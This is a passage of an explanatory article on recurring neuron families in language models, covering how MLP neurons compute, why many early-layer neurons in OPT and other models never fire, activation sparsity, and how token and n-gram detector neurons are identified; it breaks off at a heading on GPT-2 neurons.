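# Recurring neuron families in language models: dead, token-detecting, positional, prediction and suppression neurons

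## What is a neuron in a language model, and how are neurons sorted into families?

A neuron in a language model is a small computing unit inside one of the model's layers. Even a small model has tens of thousands of them. A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers who examine neurons one at a time keep reporting the same few kinds. Some neurons in the early layers never respond to any text. Others respond to a single word, or to a position in the text regardless of the words. Some neurons near the end of the model raise or lower the probability of a whole group of words, such as years or pronouns.

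Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if different models contain the same kinds of neurons, an analysis of one applies to others, and researchers might one day compile something like a periodic table of neurons. Otherwise, manual work on one model teaches little about the rest. Their paper and the earlier *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) introduced or popularised most of the family names used below. Both studied models with older designs than most current ones.

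### From the residual stream to a single neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts out representing the token. The model then applies a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network or FFN), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the stream. After the last block, the model uses a matrix called the unembedding to compare the stream with one vector per vocabulary token, producing a score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

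The MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the residual stream after normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales the vector to mean zero and a standard spread. Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron and holds its input weights. The neuron multiplies them with x entry by entry, sums the results, adds its own entry of b_in (the bias), and passes the total through the activation function σ. The result is the neuron's activation. Each column of W_out holds one neuron's output weights, and the layer adds that column to the stream, scaled by the activation.

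For example, suppose the stream has four entries, and a neuron has input weights (1, 1, −1, 0), bias −1 and output weights (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Suppose also that σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. At a position where x = (1, 1, −1, −1), the weighted sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, and adding the bias gives 2. The activation is therefore 2, and the neuron adds 2 × (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5) = (0, 1, 0, −1) to the stream. At another position, where x = (−1, 1, 1, −1), the weighted sum is −1, and adding the bias gives −2. The activation is then zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the stream.

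The same numbers give the neuron's effect on the prediction. Suppose the unembedding vector for "coffee" is (0, 1, 0, −1). Its product with the output weights is 1, and the activation doubles that, so the logit of "coffee" rises by 2. This multiplies its probability by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The logit of a token with the vector (1, 0, 1, 0) does not rise. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) call the product with the output weights the static score, since it depends only on the weights, and the activation the dynamic coefficient, since it changes with the text. The calculation leaves out the last normalisation and anything that later layers do with the neuron's output, so it is most reliable for neurons near the end of the model.

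An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. *μ-MoE* (2025) lists 3,072 neurons per layer for the smallest OPT model and 36,864 for the 66-billion-parameter one, as many as in all twelve layers of the smallest model combined. MLP layers also hold most of a model's weights. In the larger OPT model, they hold 43.4 billion of the 66 billion, according to *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022).

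### When is a neuron active?

A neuron's output depends on its activation function, σ. ReLU, the simplest activation function in wide use, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero. A neuron that uses ReLU is therefore either on or off, and it contributes nothing when off. Voita and colleagues could base their whole study on this distinction, recording only whether each activation was zero.

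GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the example above, it would return 1.95 instead of 2, and about −0.05 instead of 0. For negative inputs, GELU returns a small negative number, never below about −0.17, so a neuron that would be off under ReLU still writes a small multiple of its output weights, with the sign reversed. Calling a GELU neuron "active" therefore requires a cut-off. Gurnee and colleagues count activations above zero, which is a sensible convention, though it treats 0.01 as active and −0.15 as inactive.

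Recent models such as Llama, OLMo and Gemma have gated MLPs, where the question is harder still. Each neuron has a second set of input weights, the gate, and its activation is the product of two readings:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish closely resembles GELU. With a gate reading of 3 and a second reading of −2, the activation is about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts about 5.7 times its output weights. If the second reading were +2, it would add them instead. The same neuron can therefore promote certain tokens in one context and suppress them in another. The small negative values of Swish can also matter. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B that lowers the logit of "again" when its activation is positive. After a word like "once", where "again" could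 plausibly follow, a slightly negative gate value reverses the sign of the activation, and the neuron raises the logit of "again". Counting zero activations would miss this effect, so the ReLU definitions of "dead" and "active" need to be changed for gated models.

### Two ways to define a family

One way to sort neurons is by what activates them. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the activations, and look for what the activating inputs share. This yields dead neurons (nothing activates them), token detectors (a few particular tokens do) and positional neurons (the place in the context decides). Gurnee and colleagues automated part of the search with several hundred yes-or-no labels, for instance whether a token contains a digit or, with the help of a grammar-tagging program, whether it is a plural. For each neuron and label they computed

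1 − [(1 − β) · variance where the label is "no" + β · variance where it is "yes"] / total variance

with β the share of tokens labelled "yes". A value near 1 means that the label accounts for almost all the ups and downs of the neuron; near 0, it accounts for none of them. The method can only find kinds for which somebody has thought of a label, and topics are much harder to label than spelling or grammar.

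The other way to sort neurons is by their output weights, which doesn't require any text. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. A prediction neuron has large positive numbers for a coherent set of tokens and numbers near zero for most others, while a suppression neuron has large negative numbers for such a set. Entropy neurons change how spread out the probabilities are but barely change the ranking of tokens.

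A neuron can belong to two families at once, because one scheme sorts neurons by their input side and the other by their output side. Voita and colleagues show a neuron in an early layer of OPT-66B that fires on various spellings of "weather" and whose output weights promote "patterns" and "conditions". It is a token detector by activation, but its output weights act much like those of a prediction neuron. The shares of the different families in a model therefore need not add up to 100%, and a neuron missing from one list may well appear on another. Gerstner and Schütze add a scheme that compares a neuron's input and output weights to determine whether it strengthens or weakens the direction it detects. For their main case studies, they chose six neurons that are all prediction or suppression neurons, and each falls in a different class of the new scheme.

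Sorting neurons into families also assumes that each neuron does one describable thing. A neuron that responds to one concept is called monosemantic, but many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic if one inspects only the texts that activate it most strongly, because those may all concern one topic while weaker activations are scattered over others. Gurnee and colleagues raise the possibility that the near-duplicate neurons they found within one model are polysemantic, responding to the same common feature but to different rarer ones.

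### MLP layers as key-value memories

Before anyone had named these families, the influential paper *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) described what MLP neurons do in general. It points out that the MLP formula is almost the same as that of a neural memory, which stores pairs of keys and values. A neural memory compares an input with every key and returns the values, weighted by how well their keys match. In an MLP layer, a neuron's input weights act as the key and its output weights as the value. The only formal difference is that the memory uses a softmax where the MLP layer uses an activation function such as ReLU. The paper's main claim is that each key matches patterns in text and that its value favours the tokens likely to follow them.

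To test the first half, they took a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one repeated pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6. That average is hard to reconcile with the idea that most neurons are monosemantic, though some of the patterns may be variants of one another. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, often a shared last word, and from layer 10 upwards they more often involved topic or meaning.

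The evidence for the second half of the claim is weaker. The team checked whether the token that a neuron's output weights favour most is the one that followed the text fragment that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10, this almost never happened. In higher layers the rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still leaves most neurons without a match. The test is strict because it compares a single token with a single example. The low rate in early layers may also only mean that those layers represent tokens differently from the last layer, so the unembedding decodes them incorrectly.

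In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues studied the output side in more detail. Annotators looked at the 30 tokens that each sampled neuron's output weights raise most. In GPT-2, they could connect 37% of these tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. The researchers concluded that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens and seldom by eliminating them, although they also found that some dominant neurons in the last few layers strongly suppressed the leading candidate. Gurnee and colleagues later amended the claim, arguing that late layers both promote and suppress tokens.

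Voita and colleagues confirm the memory view for some neurons, including token detectors like the "weather" one, but dispute it for others. A neuron that responds only to position has no textual pattern as its key, and its output weights do not seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens. The view is still used as a way of writing the layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum over neurons, and its title compares these memories with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-describe a model's activity as many rarely active features. The sum holds for every neuron by algebra, but how many neurons have a readable key and a readable value remains an open question.

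### The models behind the evidence

Three groups of models supply most of the findings, and they differ in ways that affect the neurons.

| Models | Sizes | Neurons in total | Activation function | Position information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125M to 66B | 36,864 (125M) to about 2.36 million (66B) | ReLU | learned vector for each position |
| GPT-2 replications | small and medium | 36,864 and 98,304 | GELU | learned vector for each position |
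| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 36,864 (160M) | GELU | rotary, applied inside attention |

Meta AI built OPT as an open counterpart to GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes models with up to 175 billion parameters, and Meta openly released those with up to 66 billion. Voita and colleagues studied one model of each released size. The 350M model differs from the others because it normalises the residual stream after each attention and MLP layer rather than before. Like GPT-2, OPT learns a separate vector for every position (*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, 2022), so the stream contains position information from the start.

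The GPT-2 replications are retrained copies of OpenAI's 2019 design, five of the small model and five of the medium one. Copies of the same size share an architecture and training data but differ in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights.

The research group EleutherAI made the Pythia models for comparisons of this kind. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each during training. Pythia's rotary scheme adds no position vector to the residual stream. The attention and MLP parts of each block run in parallel, so an MLP neuron does not receive the output of attention in its own block. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes.

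### What it means for a neuron to recur

The narrowest claim about recurrence is that a neuron recurs across seeds. This means that when two models with the same design and training data but different random seeds process the same text, a neuron in one has a counterpart in the other whose activation rises and falls with its own. Gurnee and colleagues treat changing the seed as the smallest possible change, so the match rate across seeds, 1–5% of neurons, is a rough ceiling on the rate to expect after larger changes.

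Recurrence across model sizes usually means only that the same families appear, even if no individual neuron has a counterpart in another model. Voita and colleagues, for example, counted how many neurons of each kind their models have and in which layers, without pairing neurons of the 125M model with neurons of the 66B model.

Training checkpoints are snapshots of a single model at different points in training. If a token detector is present both halfway through and at the end, it has persisted, which is weaker evidence that the family recurs than finding one in two separate training runs. Checkpoints are more useful for showing when a family appears.

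Model families such as OPT, Pythia and the gated Llama models differ in their training data, activation function, treatment of position and often their tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. OPT uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but Pythia has its own, and when two models cut a sentence differently, they have no shared positions at which to compare activations directly. Most claims across model families are therefore about kinds of neurons and the layers where they occur. When a neuron family is missing from a new model, it is often hard to tell which of these differences is responsible.

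## Why do many early-layer neurons never fire?

In the early layers of a large ReLU model, most neurons can stay inactive on ordinary text. Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens through each OPT model and counted a neuron as dead if its activation was zero at every position. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead, so more than 25,000 neurons in a single layer added nothing to the residual stream.

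The text included Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, computer code, mathematics problems, court opinions, medical abstracts and proceedings of the European Parliament. Some of it came from held-out parts of the datasets on which Meta had trained OPT, so unfamiliar text probably doesn't explain why the neurons never fired.

The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, while almost every neuron in the second half fired at least once. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. Live neurons fired least often in the layers with the most dead neurons, where many respond only to a particular word or short phrase. Comparisons between models that rely on correlation leave out dead neurons, because an activation that never varies can't correlate with anything.

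### What 20 million silent tokens prove

A neuron that has never fired might still fire on the next token. Suppose that it fires with probability p at each position, independently of all other positions. The chance that it stays silent for n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. With 95% confidence, then,

p ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 million tokens, the bound is 1.5 firings per 10 million tokens, or one every 6.7 million. OPT's training text had about 180 billion tokens, so a neuron firing at this rate would have fired some 27,000 times during training, which seems often enough to learn something. A detector of an uncommon surname or a chemical compound could therefore appear dead in a sample of that size.

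The bound is weaker in practice because real tokens are not independent. A surname that is missing from almost every document may appear thirty times in the one article about its bearer. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the sample would contain 20,000 documents. If we treated only whole documents as independent, we could conclude only that a silent neuron fires in fewer than 1.5 of every 10,000 documents. The right bound probably lies between these two.

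If every neuron in a layer fired at the upper bound given by the rule of three, only about 5% would stay silent for 20 million tokens, but 70% did. For a single shared rate to leave 70% silent, it would have to be about 1.8 in 100 million, or one firing every 56 million tokens. Neurons surely don't share one rate, and the calculation again assumes independent tokens, but it suggests that most of the silent neurons either never fire or fire much less often than the upper bound.

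Sample size also affects counts of dead features in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies sparse autoencoders rather than MLP neurons. The paper found that counts from a single batch of text were noisy because rare features often looked dead. It favored a window of 10,000 training steps, which covers 10 to 50 million tokens. The OPT sample falls within that range.

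Adding more text would be a better test than any calculation from a single sample. As the sample grew, detectors of rare patterns would begin to fire and the count of dead neurons would keep falling, but it would level off above zero if some neurons can't fire at all. Voita and colleagues accept that either reading is possible, but they argue that it makes little difference to their explanation, since a neuron that fires only for one very rare pattern still has a dedicated function.

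Some neurons are effectively dead because they fire only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text contains. For many neurons, most activations occur on the special token that marks the beginning of a sequence. A neuron that fires only on that token is alive by a strict definition, but it does nothing at every later position.

### Do early layers have neurons to spare?

Voita and colleagues attribute the dead neurons to the ratio of concepts to neurons. Early layers mostly encode shallow patterns such as words, word forms and short phrases, which are few enough that one could perhaps list them. A wide layer can dedicate a separate neuron to each of many patterns and still have neurons left over. Later layers encode meaning, which involves far more fine distinctions than there are neurons, so neurons have to be shared and none is left unused.

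This account fits the main observations. It predicts that dead neurons sit in early layers and that larger models have more of them, since a wider layer has more neurons for roughly the same set of shallow patterns. It also predicts that live neurons fire most rarely where dead ones are most common, because both result from giving each pattern its own neuron. But nobody made these predictions in advance, and the evidence comes from one family of models. The account is also consistent with the silent neurons being either truly dead or responsive only to something rare, so settling that question wouldn't test it.

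Spare capacity explains why a model can do without some of its neurons, but not how those neurons stopped firing. A surplus neuron could just as well have become a duplicate of a useful one, or gone on firing with negligible output weights. Before training, a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is about as likely to be positive as negative, so the neuron fires on roughly half of its inputs. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in a small GPT-style model with 162 million parameters and a squared ReLU activation function, which squares positive inputs and turns all others into zero. About 50% of the activations were zero at the start, and the share rose quickly to 82% during training. Something in training must therefore push activations towards zero.

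### How training can kill a ReLU neuron

The usual proposed explanation is dying ReLU. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the prediction error would respond to a small change in that weight. ReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs, so when a neuron's input is negative, changing it slightly has no effect on the output, and the neuron's input weights receive no gradient. Its output weights receive none either, because their gradient is proportional to the neuron's activation, which is zero. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025), which studies small networks rather than language models, uses the standard definition of a dead ReLU neuron as one whose input is negative for every training example, so that its weights and bias stop changing.

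Neurons in a gated MLP can also die if the gate uses ReLU. When a neuron's gate is shut, the gradients for its gate weights, its second set of input weights and its output weights are all zero. A neuron whose gate is shut on all text can therefore recover only if earlier layers change enough to alter its input.

Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Gradients counteract this shrinkage in live neurons, but a dead neuron receives no gradient, so its input weights drift towards zero. The shrinkage doesn't revive the neuron, because multiplying all of its weights by the same positive factor leaves the sign of the weighted sum unchanged. If this is what happens, neurons that died early should have unusually small input weights at the end of training.

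In *Stochastic activations* (2025), Lomeli, Douze and colleagues trained a gated 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU on 47 billion tokens and found that, for a large fraction of neurons, the length of the gate weights was less than a thousandth of the layer's average. They then trained a model with SiLU (also called Swish) and switched to ReLU only for the last 5% of training. That model had no such near-zero weights. SiLU still has a slope of about −0.09 at an input of −3, so a neuron well into the negative range can keep learning. The comparison is good evidence that training with ReLU from the start produced the dead neurons.

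The evidence about weight decay is weaker. The team used a decay setting of 0.1 and did not vary it. Their optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) was AdamW, which normally multiplies each weight at every step by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. The paper lists two learning rates, 0.003 and a scheduled peak of 0.0008. Over roughly 47,000 steps, a neuron that received no gradient from the start would keep about 0.08% of its original weight length if the peak were 0.003, but about 15% if it were 0.0008. Weight decay alone could explain the near-zero weights only if the peak were 0.003.

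In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) tried to make activations sparse by training gated ReLU models with an L1 penalty. The penalty adds the average absolute activation, times a chosen coefficient, to the error being reduced in training, which pushes activations toward zero. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with their recommended coefficient, 0.00002, more than 30% of neurons were inactive, averaged across layers.

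They counted a neuron as dead at a given training step if it never fired during that step, which covers about 1.05 million tokens. By the rule of three, this only limits its firing rate to about 3 in a million tokens, 19 times the limit for OPT. Some of these neurons might therefore detect rare patterns, but they would still fire far less often than the rest. On average, 29 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer fired at each token. If 30% of the neurons were dead, the others would have fired an average of about 7,700 times each per training step.

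The timing also suggests that training produces dead neurons. Their number reached its typical level after about 1,000 steps, or a billion of the 30 billion training tokens, and was higher when the penalty was stronger. The team then tried two ways to prevent dead neurons. In the first, they trained for 5,000 steps without any penalty and raised the coefficient gradually over the next 5,000. In the second, they checked after each step for neurons whose gates were always shut and mixed a little random noise into their gate weights, replacing a tenth of the old values. Both methods removed almost all dead neurons without changing the text or the number of neurons in the model, so rare patterns and surplus neurons alone can't explain the original 30%.

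### What did the dead neurons cost?

Reviving roughly a third of the neurons in the noise experiment barely changed the model's performance. Its final prediction error (cross-entropy) was 2.298 with the treatment and 2.297 without it. Its average score on seven reasoning tests was 46.6% with the treatment and 46.2% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

That result gives some support to the idea of spare capacity. The model seems to have had more neurons than it needed, and training with ReLU and the penalty shut some of them off. Voita and colleagues may be right that early layers have spare neurons without having identified why those neurons never fire.

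Lomeli and colleagues attach more importance to the dead neurons. They attribute their full method's advantage over ordinary ReLU training to removing them, but their own results make this doubtful. Training with SiLU and switching to ReLU at the end removed the dead neurons, but they report that this alone did not improve performance. Performance improved only when they also chose at random between ReLU and SiLU for negative inputs during the main part of training. Removing the dead neurons may still have been necessary for that improvement.

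Both teams studied gated models rather than OPT. Meta has released OPT's weights, so researchers could measure their lengths too. If most of OPT's dead neurons had tiny input weights, that would suggest they died early in training. Input weights of ordinary length would make it more plausible that the neurons respond to rare patterns or died late.

The training explanation is also incomplete. A ReLU neuron can die in any layer, yet the second half of OPT has almost no dead neurons. Cetin and colleagues found that activity in their sparse model was lowest in the first two layers and peaked around layer 6, so depth clearly matters in their models as well. The limited number of shallow patterns is still the best available explanation for this unevenness. The most plausible account of OPT combines the two explanations, with early layers able to lose neurons without much harm and ReLU making those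 losses hard to reverse. Nobody has tested this combination directly.

### The exception: OPT-350M

The OPT model with 350 million parameters has no dead neurons. Size can't be the reason, since Voita and colleagues found them in both the smaller 125M model and the larger ones. The 350M model also lacks the highly selective early neurons of the others, although it does have positional neurons.

Unlike the other OPT models, OPT-350M applies LayerNorm, the normalisation step, after each attention and MLP layer rather than before. It therefore normalises the whole residual stream, while the other models normalise only a copy and leave the stream itself unchanged. The MLP receives a normalised vector in both designs, so extreme input sizes alone can't explain the difference between the models. The cause may be how gradients reach the early layers, or how much of the original token survives repeated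 normalisation. Voita and colleagues don't propose a mechanism.

An explanation based only on the text doesn't easily account for this exception. OPT-350M processes the same words and phrases as the other OPT models, so if a short list of shallow patterns were enough to leave neurons idle, some of its neurons should be idle too. The position of a normalisation step has apparently changed the outcome. Defenders of the capacity view could reply that OPT-350M spreads its early patterns over many neurons instead of assigning one neuron to each. Its lack of selective neurons is consistent with that reply. The case shows that design matters, but it doesn't show why, because there is only one model of this kind and no second version with the normalisation moved.

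### What can "dead" mean in GELU and gated models?

Most current models use GELU or SiLU, and the ReLU definition identifies almost no dead neurons in them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter SiLU model of Lomeli and colleagues, 0.0002% of activations were exactly zero. Cetin and colleagues counted all 5,632 neurons per layer as active when they used SiLU without a penalty. One could instead call a neuron dead if its activation never rises above some small threshold, but the result would depend on the threshold and on how strongly the neuron's output weights amplify small values.

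*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) defines dead neurons by their learning as well as their activity. It studies models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats the accumulated gradients of a whole weight matrix together and gives all the independent directions of change in the matrix (its singular vectors) the same strength. An MLP's input matrices have one row per neuron and more rows than columns. In matrices of this shape, the rows of an update can differ in size even when its directions have equal strength, so some neurons can receive far smaller updates than others.

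A neuron's leverage is the squared length of its row in Muon's update. If the matrix has m rows and n columns, the average leverage is n/m. If a neuron's accumulated gradient has length at most ε, its leverage is at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the gradient matrix. When σ is not too small, a neuron with a very weak gradient must get a very weak update. It learns little, contributes little and goes on receiving weak gradients. This loop can occur without an activation function that has a flat side. It appeared in the paper's gated SiLU models and, in much the same form, in models with squared ReLU.

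To look for it in released models, the team froze the weights of Rnj-1, a gated GELU model with 8.3 billion parameters, and accumulated gradients for 1,000 steps. They called a neuron dead if its leverage was below 1% of the average in both input matrices and its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median. On ordinary web text, 5,633 of the model's 524,288 neurons were dead, or about 1.1%. Most were in the early layers, and in every layer after layer 10, fewer than 0.1% of neurons were dead.

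A second model, Laguna-XS.2, had a much higher rate of dead neurons in its first layer, at 28.6% (2,341 of 8,192). Its later layers divide the MLP into many small networks called experts, whose input matrices have fewer rows than columns. The theory predicts that Muon will update all rows of such matrices about equally, and the team found no dead neurons in the experts.

The team repeated the test on a second collection of web text and on collections of code and mathematics. In Rnj-1, about 99.8% of the dead neurons were the same on all four collections. This counts against one version of the rare-pattern explanation, because a neuron specialised in programming syntax should appear dead on prose but fire on code. The dead neurons could still respond to something rare in all four collections. The team presents this part of its work as preliminary, partly because nobody outside the two developers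 has the original training data. There is also only one snapshot of each model, whereas the mechanism involves weak updates throughout training.

Both conditions in the definition are necessary. In the later layers of Rnj-1, a noticeable share of neurons had low leverage but large activations. Such a neuron may already have learned a useful feature and need little further adjustment, so it would be a mistake to count it as dead based on its gradient alone.

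As in the ReLU experiments, changing the training procedure was enough to eliminate dead neurons. Dewulf and colleagues did this in their own training runs by forcing all rows of the update to have the same length. The effect on average benchmark scores was mixed. With 340 million parameters, their simplest correction raised the score from 45.6% to 45.8%, but with 1.1 billion it lowered the score from 56.0% to 55.5%. Their more elaborate method, Aurora, raised the larger model's score to 57.2%. Aurora also preserves more of Muon's original update, so we can't attribute the improvement to the revived neurons alone.

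These figures can't extend the trend that Voita and colleagues found across OPT sizes. An OPT neuron that is dead on a sample of text contributes nothing there, so deleting it would leave every prediction on that sample unchanged. A dead neuron in Rnj-1 contributes little compared with its neighbours, but many small contributions could add up. The models also differ in optimiser, activation function and training data. Dead neurons cluster in early layers in both sets of results, so their location is better supported than the 70% figure.

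### How do dead neurons differ from sparse activations?

A dead neuron is at zero for every token. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons at zero for a given token, and reports that a model leaves 90% of its neurons unused usually refer to this measure. If each neuron in a layer of 100 fires on a different 5% of tokens, an average of 95% are off for a given token, but none is dead. If five neurons instead fire on every token and the other 95 never fire, activation sparsity is still 95%, but 95 neurons are dead.

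The experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models show that the two properties can come apart in practice:

| Models | Training | Zeros at an average token | Dead neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetin and colleagues | ReLU with an L1 penalty | 99.5% | over 30% |
| Cetin and colleagues | the same, with noise added to dead neurons | 99.5% | almost none |
| Lomeli and colleagues | ReLU throughout | 94.8% | a large fraction |
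| Lomeli and colleagues | SiLU, then ReLU for the last 5% | 79.9% | none |

One team counts a neuron as dead if it doesn't fire during a training step, and the other if its weights are near zero, so comparisons are reliable only within each pair. In the first pair, reviving the dead neurons left the number of active neurons per token at 29 but spread the activity over a larger pool of neurons.

High sparsity can also arise without any penalty. In the unpenalised ReLU model of Cetin and colleagues, an average of 911 of 5,632 neurons (about 16%) fired per token. Zhu and colleagues measured 92.7% zeros in Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses squared ReLU, and the average was at least 91.8% in each of 256 batches of text. We can't infer the number of dead neurons from these averages, because different neurons may have been off each time.

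The number of neurons that fire also varies widely between tokens. In the penalised model of Cetin and colleagues, the highest number for any token in a layer was often more than ten times the average. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "gov", whose continuations are easy to guess, activated the fewest neurons. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", which carry a lot of information about the passage, activated many more. So did the first few positions of a text, where the model has little context. A neuron that almost never fires may be reserved for such cases.

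In gated models with GELU or SiLU, researchers have to set activations to zero themselves. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the largest activations at each token until they make up a chosen share of the total absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. If four neurons had activations of 6, −3, 0.6 and 0.4, the total would be 10. Keeping 90% of it would mean keeping the first two neurons and zeroing the others, a sparsity of 50%. The team then looks for the highest sparsity at which the model retains at least 99% of its original accuracy.

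In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, this limit tended to rise with model size. Larger OPT models similarly had more dead neurons and rarer activations, but the limit measures how many neurons a model can do without at a single token. Those neurons are selected again at each token, so a neuron that is unnecessary in most contexts may be essential in a few. The limit also varied considerably between tasks, and models generally tolerated more zeros on tasks where their accuracy was already high.

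## Which neurons detect particular tokens and n-grams?

A token detector is a neuron that activates almost only, and almost always, on a few particular tokens. An n-gram detector does the same for a short sequence of tokens, such as a pair (bigram) or a triple (trigram).

A single neuron can detect a token because its bias and activation function act as a threshold. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum is 8 when the current token is "weather", 5 when it is "climate" and below 3 for every other token, then with a bias of −6 and ReLU, the activation is 2 for "weather" and zero for everything else. To detect the bigram "social security", attention first has to bring information about "social" to the position of "security", because an MLP layer works on each position separately. If each word then adds 3 to the weighted sum and the bias is −4, the activation is zero when only one word is present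 and 2 when both are.

### The three-step test for OPT

Voita and colleagues searched for token detectors in the first half of each OPT model, using more than 5 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they proceeded as follows:

1. Count how many different tokens it takes to account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations, and keep the neuron if the number is between one and five.
2. List the tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the times they occur.
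3. Call the neuron a token detector if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its activations.

They left out the token that marks the beginning of a sequence.

The following invented counts describe a "weather" neuron with 1,000 activations. OPT's tokenizer includes the space before a word in the token, so "weather" is tokenized differently with and without the space.

| Token | Occurrences | Activations | Share of occurrences |
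|---|---|---|---|
| "weather" after a space | 700 | 690 | 98.6% |
| "Weather" after a space | 200 | 196 | 98.0% |
| "weather" without a space | 75 | 74 | 98.7% |
| "climate" after a space | 400 | 20 | 5.0% |
| all others | about 5 million | 20 | close to 0% |

The three forms of "weather" account for 960 of the 1,000 activations, so three tokens are enough for the first step. All three also pass the second step, while "climate" does not. Since the tokens that pass account for 96% of the activations, the neuron is a token detector.

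The second step removes neurons that depend on context. If this neuron fired on the most common form of "weather" only in forecasts, for example 300 times out of 700, that form would drop off the list, and the other two forms would account for only 270 of 610 activations, or 44%. The third step removes neurons that also respond to something else. If the neuron fired on half of the occurrences of "climate", it would still pass the first step with four tokens, but the forms of "weather" would account for only 81% of its activations.

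The limit of five applies only to the first step, so a detector can respond to more than five tokens. One neuron in layer 10 of OPT-66B detects eight, all forms of "he", "him" and "himself". Presumably five or fewer of these are common enough to account for 95% of its activations.

### How OPT divides tokens among its layers

OPT-66B has 5,351 token detectors, more than any of the smaller models. They make up only 0.2% of its neurons, or about 0.5% of those in the first half of the model. Their share of live neurons is larger but still small, since many early neurons are dead. Most token detectors respond to variants of one word that differ in capitalisation, ending or whether a space comes first. A "school" neuron, for example, also fires on "schools", "schooling" and the fragment "chool".

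In the smaller OPT models, the number of detectors per layer first rises with depth and then falls. Models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors in the first layer, and the number then changes in three stages, each a steady rise or decline. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models reason in more distinct stages. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the counts measure only how many detectors each layer has.

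Each layer of OPT-66B has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, roughly a fifth of the vocabulary. Most of the tokens a layer detects have no detector in any earlier layer. Voita and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, with layers handling different tokens in parallel instead of each building on the one before.

Chance alone could produce much of this pattern. If a layer's 1,500 tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and earlier layers had already covered 10,000, four-fifths of them would still be new on average. The tokens that real layers detect are probably not random. If every layer detected mostly common words, for instance, we would expect more repeats, and a low overlap would then be informative. But a low overlap could have explanations other than a division of labour. A detector's output stays in the residual stream,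 so detecting the same token again in a later layer adds little. Detectors also tend to write against the token that activated them, which could make that token harder for later layers to detect.

### Trigram detectors in OPT

For bigrams, Voita and colleagues only sorted neurons by how many different bigrams account for 95% of their activations. For trigrams, they ran the full test, raising the limit per neuron from five tokens to 50 trigrams. Larger models had more trigram detectors, and each layer again detected mostly trigrams that earlier layers had not. The number of trigrams with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters, a sharper change than any they describe for single tokens.

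The trigram counts are harder to interpret. If a trigram occurs only once in the sample and the neuron fires on it, the neuron has fired on 100% of its occurrences, so the second step excludes little when trigrams are rare, as most are in 5 million tokens. The three steps also don't exclude detectors of rare single tokens. If a surname occurs 40 times, it ends at most 40 different trigrams, so a neuron that detects the surname alone would also qualify as a trigram detector. The jump at 30 billion parameters may be real, but part of it could come from detectors of rare tokens.

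### Unigram, alphabet and previous-token neurons in GPT-2

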